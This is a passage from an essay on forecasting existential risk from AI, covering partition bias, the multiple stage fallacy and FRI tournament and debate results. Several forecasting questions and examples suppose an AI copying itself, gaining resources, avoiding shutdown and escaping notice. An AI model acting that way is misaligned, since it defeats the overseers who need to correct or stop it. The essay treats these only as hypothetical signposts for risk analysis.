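The choice of which scenarios to list can distort their probabilities even when those probabilities add up to 1. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal share for every event on the list. They think people typically start with equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. The probability people give an event therefore depends on how the alternatives are divided up, which psychologists call partition dependence.

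The wording of a question can be enough to change how people divide up the possibilities. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, describe a 2003 study in which people read part of a letter recommending a job candidate and estimated the candidate's chance of success. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested a choice among all the candidates. In their own experiment with 603 Americans, they reproduced most of the 2003 study's findings, but with weaker effects, and found no consistent effect on people's willingness to bet.

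The question "Will AI destroy humanity?" has two possible answers, which suggests a starting probability of 50% for catastrophe. A market that lists one bad future among five suggests 20%, and a table with one row for catastrophe and nine for survival suggests 10%.

### What a list leaves out gets too little

A forecaster can't list every future, so a partition needs a residual. Experiments with fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail, suggest that the residual will usually be too small. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people trees for a car that won't start, with four to eight branches such as a weak battery, a faulty fuel system and "all other problems". When the researchers removed some of the branches, people should have counted the causes on them under "all other problems".

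"Fault Trees: Sensitivity of Estimated Failure Probabilities to Problem Representation" (1978) tested whether people notice when causes are missing from a list. Participants saw a fault tree, a branching diagram of reasons a car might not start, and estimated how often each branch was to blame. When some branches were removed, participants should have raised their figure for "all other problems" to cover them, but most didn't raise it enough. Experienced mechanics raised it by only about half as much as they should have, and people who were not mechanics did worse. Splitting one branch into two also made it seem more important. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects, so the length of an explanation may matter less than the number of headings.

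Redelmeier and colleagues ran a similar test with 59 physicians at Stanford, who read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The others had a list that also named appendicitis and two more diagnoses. They gave these three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, though together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The extra 19 points came from ectopic pregnancy and gastroenteritis, which fell from 31% to 16%.

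People may keep "all other problems" small because they don't think of what is missing, or because they trust whoever wrote the list to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested the second explanation in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES* by giving people more and less credible stories about where a fault tree came from. Trust might be a good reason to keep the category small if a car manufacturer drew the tree, but it is a poor reason for forecasters judging their own lists of futures with AI.

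Suppose the futures a forecaster has forgotten deserve 20% of the probability, but the forecaster gives the residual only 10%. The other ten percentage points have gone to the listed scenarios. If nine of those are survival scenarios and one is a catastrophe, most of the ten points have probably gone to survival, even if the forgotten futures were mostly catastrophes. The forecaster therefore needs two residuals, one for unknown ways to survive and one for unknown catastrophes. A single residual would also break the rule that all the futures in a scenario have the same outcome.

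### Many required steps can make an event look too unlikely

Yudkowsky calls the opposite mistake the multiple stage fallacy. Almost any event can look improbable if someone breaks it into many steps, asks for a probability for each and multiplies them. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 described six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which he went on to win.

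People using this method may forget that each step's probability should assume that all the earlier steps succeeded. A candidate who had survived four stages that Silver expected to be hard would have shown that Silver had misjudged the race, and should have had much better than even odds at the fifth. People also avoid probabilities close to 100%, even for steps that are almost certain. If six steps each have an 80% chance, the chance of all six is 26%, but estimating each step at 70% lowers the result to 12%. Some of the steps may also not be necessary, because the event could happen another way.

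Multiplying the probabilities is still correct if the forecaster avoids these errors. Judging the whole chain by feel instead has its own bias. Tversky and Kahneman report that in earlier studies, people generally gave a combination of events a higher probability than their own estimates for the separate events implied. A product far below someone's gut feeling may therefore mean that the gut feeling is too high.

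A forecaster can test for the fallacy by also building a chain for the opposite outcome. Suppose a chain of six required steps gives a 2% chance of catastrophe, and another chain of six gives a 10% chance of survival. The two should add up to 100% but total only 12%, so at least one chain has left out other routes to its outcome or given its steps probabilities that are too low.

The note on Yudkowsky's market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, describes the reverse of the fallacy. Yudkowsky had written 15 stories about how things might turn out well, which he said gave traders 15 chances to overrate a story, and the answers were too short to list the reasons each was unlikely. Dividing good outcomes into more pieces, he wrote, need not make them more probable. One of the market's answers makes fun of the practice, and traders had it at 3% in March 2026. The market's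 prices assume an okay outcome, so the long list can't make them overstate the chance of one, but it can lead a reader to overestimate that chance.

The four-layer calculation is open to both mistakes, and both push the risk estimate down. It lists four ways to survive but no separate ways to die, and it makes doom depend on four failures in a row. Questioning a survival scenario step by step pushes the estimate up, because each new doubt makes that scenario look less likely while its alternatives are left out.

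### One forecaster, four answers

A simple model shows how much the list can matter. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, start from the idea that a judged probability is a mixture of what the evidence supports and an equal share for each possibility. If catastrophe takes up *k* of the *n* items on a list, and *w* is the weight on equal shares, then

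estimate = (1 − w) × belief + w × k ÷ n.

Take a forecaster whose evidence supports a 1% risk and who puts a weight of 10% on equal shares.

| Items on the list | Estimate of the risk |
|---|---|
| One catastrophe, nine survival scenarios | 1.9% |
| One catastrophe, one survival scenario | 5.9% |
| Five catastrophes, five survival scenarios | 5.9% |
| Nine catastrophes, one survival scenario | 9.9% |

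The estimate rises fivefold between the first row and the last, although the forecaster learns nothing new. A sceptic who lists only good futures and a pessimist who lists only bad ones could reach very different estimates from the same evidence.

Listing equal numbers of good and bad futures doesn't recover the 1% either, because it pulls every estimate towards 50%, a large distortion for someone with good reasons to think the risk is tiny. Comparing two lopsided lists works better in this model. Moving from one catastrophe in ten to nine in ten raises the equal share by 80 percentage points and the estimate by 8, so the equal share's weight must be 10%. With one catastrophe in ten, the equal share therefore contributes one percentage point of the 1.9% estimate. Subtracting that point leaves 0.9%, and dividing by the remaining weight of 90% gives 1%. Real people's answers won't follow the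 formula this neatly, especially if they remember their first answer, but a large difference between the estimates from two lists shows that the estimate depends on how the forecaster wrote the lists.

### A protocol

1. Write down the estimate before listing or writing anything.
2. Unpack both sides to the same depth. Use about as many scenarios of catastrophe as of survival, with similar amounts of detail.
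3. Keep a residual on each side, and ask somebody else to suggest scenarios that belong in it.
4. Judge the parts of a story before the whole, and think in numbers of cases instead of percentages.
5. Make all the probabilities add up to 1.
6. Divide the future again in a different way, with more items on one side and then on the other, and repeat the estimate.
7. Record the new estimates beside the first one, with the reason for any change.

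The fourth step has the best experimental support. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. In the basic version, 65% of the students gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible. They made the mistake much less often when the researchers changed the questions.

| Version of the questions | Students who made the mistake |
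|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after first estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

The order of the questions had a smaller effect in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, an experiment in which 39 people estimated the chances of each of two one-off events and of both happening. Their three answers contradicted each other 62% of the time when they judged the combination first and 51% when they judged it last. Thinking in numbers of cases is also less natural for the future of humanity than for men in a survey. A forecaster would have to imagine 1,000 worlds like this one, then estimate in how many of them governments would agree a ban and how many of those bans would last until 2100.

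The evidence on the fifth step is discouraging. The Stanford physicians knew that the woman had only one condition and that their figures had to add up to 100%, yet the longer list still moved 19 points. Fixing the total removes the contradiction but not the bias in how people divide the 100%. Including a residual doesn't remove the bias either, since the people who neglected missing causes of car trouble had "all other problems" on their list throughout. This is why the third step brings in another person. If the scenarios that person suggests take 15 points from those already listed, the original residual was probably too small.

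Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail and unpacking the alternatives to whatever a doctor is focusing on, but they did not test this advice. Clemen and Ulu tried to use the structure of their model to reduce partition dependence, an approach that resembles the sixth step. None of these experiments was about AI, and all of them involved events that people could compare with past cases.

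The first and last steps show how far the exercise has moved the estimate, but they don't correct it by themselves. Suppose it has gone from 1% to 3%. According to Redelmeier and colleagues, a list can raise an estimate either by reminding people of a possibility they had overlooked or by drawing their attention to one they already had in mind. If the extra two percentage points come from a route to catastrophe that the forecaster had never considered, there is good reason to keep them. If the forecaster already knew about the route and has only pictured it more clearly, most of the increase should probably be removed.

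## What happens when forecasters are tested against each other and against events

None of the experiments on lists and stories involved AI. The closest thing to a test of the method on AI risk is the debate between eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues described it in a 2024 report, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Participants had to explain what they expected from AI, and what would change their minds, to people who strongly disagreed with them, but they did not write out survival scenarios.

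### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute chose sceptics who, in an earlier tournament, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and had explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them.

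The sceptics began by reading the case for taking AI risk seriously, and most of them later attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Each pair summarised each other's views and then looked for questions that might change their minds. Between calls, participants argued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

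The worried group's median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' stayed close to 0.1%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six gave a reason unrelated to the debate, that governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used. Both knew, for example, that the sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. One worried participant answered that survival looks "conjunctive" too, meaning many things would have to go right. One side was multiplying the probabilities of the steps to extinction, and the other those of the steps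 to survival. Working through both sets of steps, as the check for the multiple stage fallacy requires, might have shown where their numbers conflicted.

The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous first.

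### Which events would close the gap

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change a person's estimate. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the institute turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these and about an hour each on four. They estimated the probability of an event, usually by 2030, and the existential risk if it happened. The table shows the median answers for some of the questions. The groups had started with risk estimates of 0.1% and 25%.

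| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Worried: chance | Worried: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI kills many people twice, and more the second time | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
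| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment in theory | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would become ten times as worried if superforecasters did, but would not change their view if alignment researchers changed theirs. Economic growth, a common topic in debates about AI, made no difference to the median person on either side.

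The question about self-copying AI did most to narrow the gap. The middle pair of the 121 possible pairings on this question were a sceptic at 0.2% and a worried participant at 22.9%, whom the institute calls Blake and Yael. If testers found these abilities by the end of 2030, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, widening the gap. If they didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4%. Both thought the second result more likely, so on average the gap would shrink, but only by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

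The sceptics' answers could not have moved much on average. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of it ever rising above 1%, because that chance alone would put the present estimate above 0.1%. But unlikely events can still change an estimate a lot, and the two disasters in the table that raise the sceptics' estimate would multiply it by 13.

Such judgements can be unsettled. In a ten-minute version of the question, the worried group's median estimate of the risk after those disasters was 37%. In the hour-long version it was 17%, below their starting point. A disaster could be evidence that AI is dangerous, but it could also frighten governments into acting in time.

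### The same dangers, centuries apart

The two groups agreed more about the next thousand years, over which the worried participants' median probability for the broad set of bad outcomes was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. They disagreed mostly about timing. The worried participants' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping world events was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

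Yet the sceptics also gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100. Taken together, these medians imply a default future in which such AI exists for about 350 years before it displaces humans. Besides AI's lack of physical abilities, some sceptics mentioned a long tail of tasks that would still need people. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) lists the reasons for this long interval as a subject for further research, along with how much the participants' different stories of how AI goes well or badly affect their forecasts.

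Writing a scenario for those 350 years would be a good test of the sceptics' 0.12%. The writer would have to explain why people keep control after losing their advantage in cognitive work, and why competition doesn't push them to give it up. The exercise might also show that the date depends on what the sceptics counted as displacement. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the results, asked whether displacement would include people following AI advisers who really served their interests, or people slowly turning themselves into artificial minds. A sceptic who pictured only a hostile takeover might have given a much earlier date for these gentler changes.

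### What to make of the small movement

The study is good evidence that more time and better explanations of the standard arguments won't bring these two groups together, but weak evidence about which group is right. The institute picked people from the two ends of the debate, and most of the worried participants worked on the subject, so they had probably already heard the main objections.

Scientists who work with their opponents don't often give up their theories either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in such projects reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Those projects usually produced new data, while the debate over AI produced arguments and forecasts, and most of the forecasts can't be scored until 2030.

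The debate also didn't test whether writing out a default future changes anyone's mind. A sceptic could spend 80 hours explaining why extinction is unlikely without describing the year 2080. But the study did develop a way to connect beliefs about the distant future with events people can soon observe.

### Turning a default future into signposts

A signpost is an observable event that is more likely in some of a forecaster's scenarios than in others. The rule that links overall and conditional estimates for AGI applies to any such event *E*:

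P(catastrophe) = P(E) × P(catastrophe given E) + P(no E) × P(catastrophe given no E).

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 1% and gives 60% to a default future in which AI's faults appear early and developers fix them. Their signpost is that, by the end of 2028, an AI system copies itself to outside computers and runs there for a month before anyone notices. They give this a 2% chance in the default future and a 22% chance across all the others, including the catastrophes. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 22% = 10%.

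| | Now | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default future | 60% | 12% | 65.3% |
| Other ways to survive | 39% | 85.8% | 33.8% |
| Catastrophe | 1% | 2.2% | 0.87% |

The two risk estimates average back to the present one, because 0.1 × 2.2% + 0.9 × 0.87% ≈ 1%. The event would make the default future much less likely but only roughly double the risk, because this forecaster expects people to survive almost all the other futures too. Those other futures would then have a combined probability of nearly 86%, and the forecaster would need to write some of them out.

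The forecaster might feel that such an event should raise the risk to 5%. Since the event has a 10% chance of happening, scenarios that include it would then contribute 0.5% (10% × 5%), which must be half of today's 1% risk. The estimate would also have to fall to 0.56% if 2028 ended without the event. A forecaster who would say 5% if it happens and 1% if it doesn't is implying a risk of 1.4% now.

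A question needs careful wording because people can agree on it and still picture different events. One sceptic in the study objected that AI might pass the self-copying test "only barely". A worried participant is more likely to picture an AI that defies powerful governments. The forecaster should therefore say who will judge the event and how severe it must be to count.

A signpost also measures what an event reveals about the risk, which may differ from how the event changes the risk. New safety laws might reduce the risk, but governments may pass them only after something alarming has happened. So a forecaster could reasonably become more worried when such a law passes, even while thinking the law helps.

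### Conditional trees

No single question is likely to settle much, and the debate had no questions about what participants would think if two or three surprising events all happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees, described in its August 2024 report *Conditional Trees*, are meant to fill this gap. Researchers use forecasts from AI experts to build a tree of events and conditional probabilities that is as informative as possible about AI risk. Each branch can lead to a different question, because what is worth knowing in 2032 depends on what happened by 2028.

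The forecaster in the example could add a second question to each branch. If the self-copying AI appears, the most useful next question might be whether governments impose strict rules on how developers contain their systems. If it doesn't, the forecaster might care more about whether AI is doing most AI research by 2032.

| By the end of 2028 | By 2032 | Chance of both | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
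| AI copies itself and escapes notice | Strict rules | 6% | 1% |
| AI copies itself and escapes notice | No strict rules | 4% | 4% |
| No such event | AI does most AI research | 45% | 1.4% |
| No such event | People still do most of it | 45% | 0.33% |

The four risks, weighted by their chances, again average 1%. With two questions, the possible estimates range from 0.33% to 4%, whereas the first question alone allowed only 0.87% or 2.2%. The tree also shows a judgement the forecaster might not have noticed making, that an escape followed by strict rules would leave humanity no worse off than it is today.

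### The 2022 tournament and its first results

The sceptics in the debate came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, and most of the others were specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. They explained their forecasts and tried to persuade one another, and the institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

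The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For AI killing more than 10% of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

The two groups often agreed about the near future. For example, they differed by only five years on when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts said 2030 and superforecasters said 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, earlier than both groups had forecast.

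By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. These covered AI, weapons and energy, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Their accuracy is therefore little help in choosing between the two groups' estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

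The superforecasters look worse on the AI questions. According to the Longterm Wiki, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later happened, while experts gave 24.6%. Both figures are low partly because they cover only events that happened. If a forecaster correctly gives each of ten events a 10% chance, one of them will probably happen, and the forecast for that one will look too low. Experts may also have given higher probabilities than superforecasters did to advances that didn't happen. Still, both groups appear to have underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters more than experts.

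### Forecasts of AI since then

Superforecasters have since moved towards the experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. (On this scale, credit cards are a 7, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10.) The gap between the groups halved in nine months. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer.

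The scale measures the size of AI's effect, not whether it is good or bad. About 70% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years to be positive. But the top of the scale is useful for testing low estimates of existential risk. By spring 2026, superforecasters put the probability that AI would be as important as the rise of humans by 2040 at 8.5% on average. For anyone who accepts that figure and puts existential risk at 0.12% overall, the risk in futures where AI becomes that important can be at most 1.4%. With an overall estimate of 1%, it could be as high as about 12%.

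In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The table gives some of the forecasts.

| Forecaster and subject | Forecast | What happened |
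|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
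| *AI 2027*: yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Most forecasters: effects on output and employment | Not yet large | Not yet large |

Todd was more bullish than most, but he still underestimated AI progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Only his revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out to have been too high, though he says revenue is still within his confidence interval.

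Other evaluations of forecasts have found smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that a survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The survey's largest error was a hacking forecast that was 20 percentage points too low, and AI hacking performance also surprised AISI in 2026.

AI progress has been slower than *AI 2027*, the best-known fast scenario, predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that the measures they could quantify had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. Progress has still been much faster than most people expected.

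Of the default futures, this record is the strongest evidence against an early technical plateau. It is weaker evidence against the view that AI is a powerful but ordinary technology, because the forecasts about the economy have held up. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly come true, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling.

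### How much faster progress should raise the risk

How much new evidence changes a low estimate depends on which step the forecaster considered unlikely. Take two forecasters who both put the existential risk from AI by 2100 at 1%. One expects AI progress to plateau, and gives dangerous AI a 5% chance of arriving and a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does. The other trusts alignment and oversight, and puts those chances at 80% and 1.25%. Suppose both decide that the events of 2025 and 2026 were four times as likely in a world heading for dangerous AI as in one that isn't, so they multiply their odds of dangerous AI arriving by four.

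| | Chance of dangerous AI before | Chance after | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a plateau | 5% | 17.4% | 1% | 3.5% |
| Trusts alignment and oversight | 80% | 94.1% | 1% | 1.2% |

The same evidence more than triples one forecaster's estimate and hardly changes the other's. The second forecaster could still have reason to raise the estimate further if faster progress leaves less time to fix problems. The panel gave higher risk estimates for rapid progress than for slow progress, which suggests that many experts see such a connection. But raising the estimate for this reason would mean changing the 1.25%, and the forecaster would need evidence about alignment and oversight to know by how much.

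The sceptics in the 2023 debate are a third case. They already thought very capable AI was likely by 2100, so evidence that it will probably come sooner can't raise that probability much. Several of them based their low estimates instead on 2100 being too early for a catastrophe. The sceptics' median estimates for the broad set of bad outcomes were 7.6% before 2100 and 12% for the century after. If the 12% was spread evenly over that century and faster progress brought everything forward by 50 years, about half of it would fall before 2100, and the estimate for that period would rise to nearly 14%. A sceptic who accepts the faster schedule has to raise the estimate by something like that, or explain why the harm wouldn't also come sooner.

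Forecasters who assume that the world changes slowly would tend to underestimate both AI progress and AI risk. If that assumption shaped both estimates, a large error in the estimate of progress is a reason to doubt the estimate of risk. But sceptics also argued that killing everyone is extremely hard, and an AI's high score in mathematics has little bearing on that.

Counting missed forecasts can overstate how much they teach us, because many misses may share one cause. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes two interpretations. One is that AI abilities rise together, so people have made a single large mistake about the years since 2022, and progress may yet return to a more normal pace. The other is that the usual method of starting from historical rates and adjusting slightly works badly for AI. Suppose a forecaster whose method is too slow for AI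 is twice as likely to miss each forecast as one whose method is sound. Ten independent misses would then multiply the odds that the method is at fault by 1,024, but ten misses caused by one surprise would only double them.

### Whether accuracy lasts

Most evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions about events at most two years away, while a forecast for 2100 covers more than 70 years. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the problem as slow feedback combined with "elusive proxies", meaning that nobody knows which early results would identify the people who are right about extinction. The tournament's questions about the next few years were often poor proxies, because people who disagreed by a factor of eight about extinction gave similar answers to them.

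The best evidence over longer periods comes from *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which covers political forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. On at least some types of question, experts still did better at 25 years ahead than a simple extrapolation of past rates, though they were much less accurate than at two years. Accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise had given no advantage even at short range.

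That result is mildly encouraging for AI experts, who did better than superforecasters on AI progress. But Tetlock and colleagues studied things that change slowly, such as national borders, while AI changes quickly. An expert on AI progress may also know little about how governments would react to an escaped AI system, or how many people could survive an engineered pandemic.

Even a large shift of trust towards the experts has a limited effect on the final estimate. Someone who gives equal weight to the tournament's two median estimates for extinction, 0.38% from the superforecasters and 3% from the experts, gets 1.7%. If they trust the experts three times as much as the superforecasters because of the record on AI progress, they get 2.3%. To go above 3%, they would need a reason to think that the experts had also underestimated the danger.

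## Who has to supply the scenarios, and testing high estimates the same way

People with low estimates have to do most of the work of writing out survival scenarios, and Cappelen and colleagues think they should. When a debate is about stories of destruction, they argue, people naturally call those stories speculative. Asking for survival scenarios puts the burden of proof on sceptics, whose own assumptions may turn out to be just as speculative. In a reply in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics welcomes the change. Cappelen and colleagues assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then ask what might save it, whereas people usually take survival for granted and estimate the chance that something goes wrong.

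The starting point wouldn't matter to a forecaster who had reasons for all 100% of their probability, but few people do. Suppose someone has reasons to put 60% on various survival scenarios and 5% on various catastrophes, but doesn't know what to do with the other 35%. A rule about the burden of proof in effect determines where that 35% goes. If survival is the default, the risk is 5%. If catastrophe is the default, it is 40%. Dividing the 35% in the same proportions as the rest gives about 8%.

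### Doubting one outcome without describing the others

JoshuaBlake, who answered Colbourn in 2023, would treat survival as the default. He reasoned that most specific hypotheses are wrong and that there is no strong evidence either way about AI, so any specific hypothesis about AI is probably wrong too. He was referring to the hypothesis that AGI will be a strong optimiser, meaning a system that pursues a single goal as far as it can. Colbourn answered that "strong optimisers won't happen" is also a specific hypothesis. He expected strong optimisers to appear unless something prevented it.

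They also disagreed about what AGI should be compared with. JoshuaBlake expected AGI to be more like a very intelligent human, because humans are the only general intelligences anyone has seen. Colbourn objected that AI shares none of the evolutionary history that produced human minds, and compared JoshuaBlake's reasoning to expecting every planet to be habitable because Earth is.

A preference for unspecific hypotheses can't settle this, because each of them could word the other's view as the specific one. JoshuaBlake had a better argument. In every scenario he had read, the risk could be no higher than the chance of strong optimisers. If all routes to catastrophe need a strong optimiser and there is a 5% chance of one, the risk can't be above 5%. But yefreitor, another commenter in the discussion, had described a route that doesn't need one. Early AI agents would be collections of models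 held together by crude fixes, with goals about as coherent as a corporation's. No single agent could defeat humanity, but many of them competing with each other could permanently end people's ability to steer civilisation. Barnett's story of slowly drifting values doesn't need a strong optimiser either, so the chance of one limits only the risk from scenarios that do.

Sanjay is also right that a person can sometimes doubt doom without being able to describe the alternatives. Nobody knows what the most popular song of 2080 will be, but anyone can be almost sure that it won't be a sea shanty in Latin, because there are countless other songs and nothing is pushing listeners towards Latin shanties. People with high estimates of AI risk think that competition between developers and the usefulness of power for almost any goal are pushing towards catastrophe. A sceptic who can't describe 2080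 therefore still needs a reason to think these pressures are weak or that something will stop them. "Killing everyone is extremely hard" is such a reason. It applies to many futures at once, and people can check it without describing how the century will go.

### When nobody knows what will happen

The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI. When the printing press and fossil fuels were new, people had no real idea what was coming. He wrote that existential risk from AI is a "distant possibility", but so is every other future anyone might imagine, and that society should go ahead with AI.

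Scott Alexander answered in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, everything will be fine. His example is a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but that would not be a reason to expect a good outcome.

Alexander looked for a better version of Cowen's argument and considered three. The first is that there are perhaps 100 possible futures and humanity dies in only one of them, so the risk is 1%. By that method, the estimated risk from the starship falls whenever somebody thinks of another harmless purpose for it, such as buying uranium or looking for converts. The second is that a claim without proof deserves a probability of zero. Alexander recalled doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people,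 when in fact nobody had studied the question. The third relies on base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before.

Alexander is right that uncertainty alone can't justify 1%, but it can't justify his own 33% either. He says he reached that figure by thinking about the question a lot, and the essay doesn't show the steps. He also says that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it 50%. But the 50% comes from dividing the possibilities into two, and the same reasoning would give each of ten possible answers 10%. Nobody is that ignorant about AI, so forecasters have to use some actual knowledge to support either a low or a high estimate.

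Cowen also argues that destruction is easier to describe than a working society, so people who keep discussing possible futures may become more pessimistic without learning anything. This point holds despite Alexander's criticism, and it identifies another bias that comes from one-sided storytelling. The bias gives forecasters a reason to distrust an estimate that rises as they talk, but it doesn't show what the right estimate is.

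### Choosing a base rate

If there have been 100 major inventions since farming began and none has killed humanity, the base rate looks like zero. Alexander replies that it looks like 100% if we instead count the times a more intelligent species of human ancestor followed a less intelligent one. By his count this has happened about a dozen times, and the older species was wiped out each time.

A simple formula avoids probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. For someone with no other information, if an outcome has happened *k* times in *n* cases, the chance that it happens next time is

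(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

The inventions then give a risk of 1 ÷ 102, or about 1%, and the species give 13 ÷ 14, or about 93%. A forecaster who is 95% sure that inventions are the right comparison and puts the other 5% on the species gets a risk of 5.6%. To keep the risk below 2%, they would have to put about 1% or less on the species.

Both comparisons are shaky. The base rate depends on how many inventions are counted, and someone who counted 1,000 major ones would get 0.1%. Fossils show that some early human species lived alongside each other for hundreds of thousands of years, so "wiped out" may be the wrong description. None of those species designed its successor, either. The lack of past extinctions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe a record that included human extinction. The lack of smaller catastrophes is better evidence, because people would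 have noticed if inventions often killed a tenth of humanity.

Base rates are most useful for ordinary cases. *Rock is Strong*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, describes a security guard who hears noises at night in a building that robbers almost never visit. He learns that it is always the wind. If he hears a noise on each of 5,000 nights and there is one robbery, he can say "wind" every time and be right 99.98% of the time. But if the noise one night is breaking glass, which accompanies half of all robberies and occurs on one in 10,000 nights without a robbery, the chance of a robbery is about 50%, despite the rule's excellent record. Sceptics who cite old technology scares are treating AI as another ordinary case. They may be right, but the record of earlier scares can't show that it is one. They have to compare AI itself with those scares.

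### Warnings that came too early

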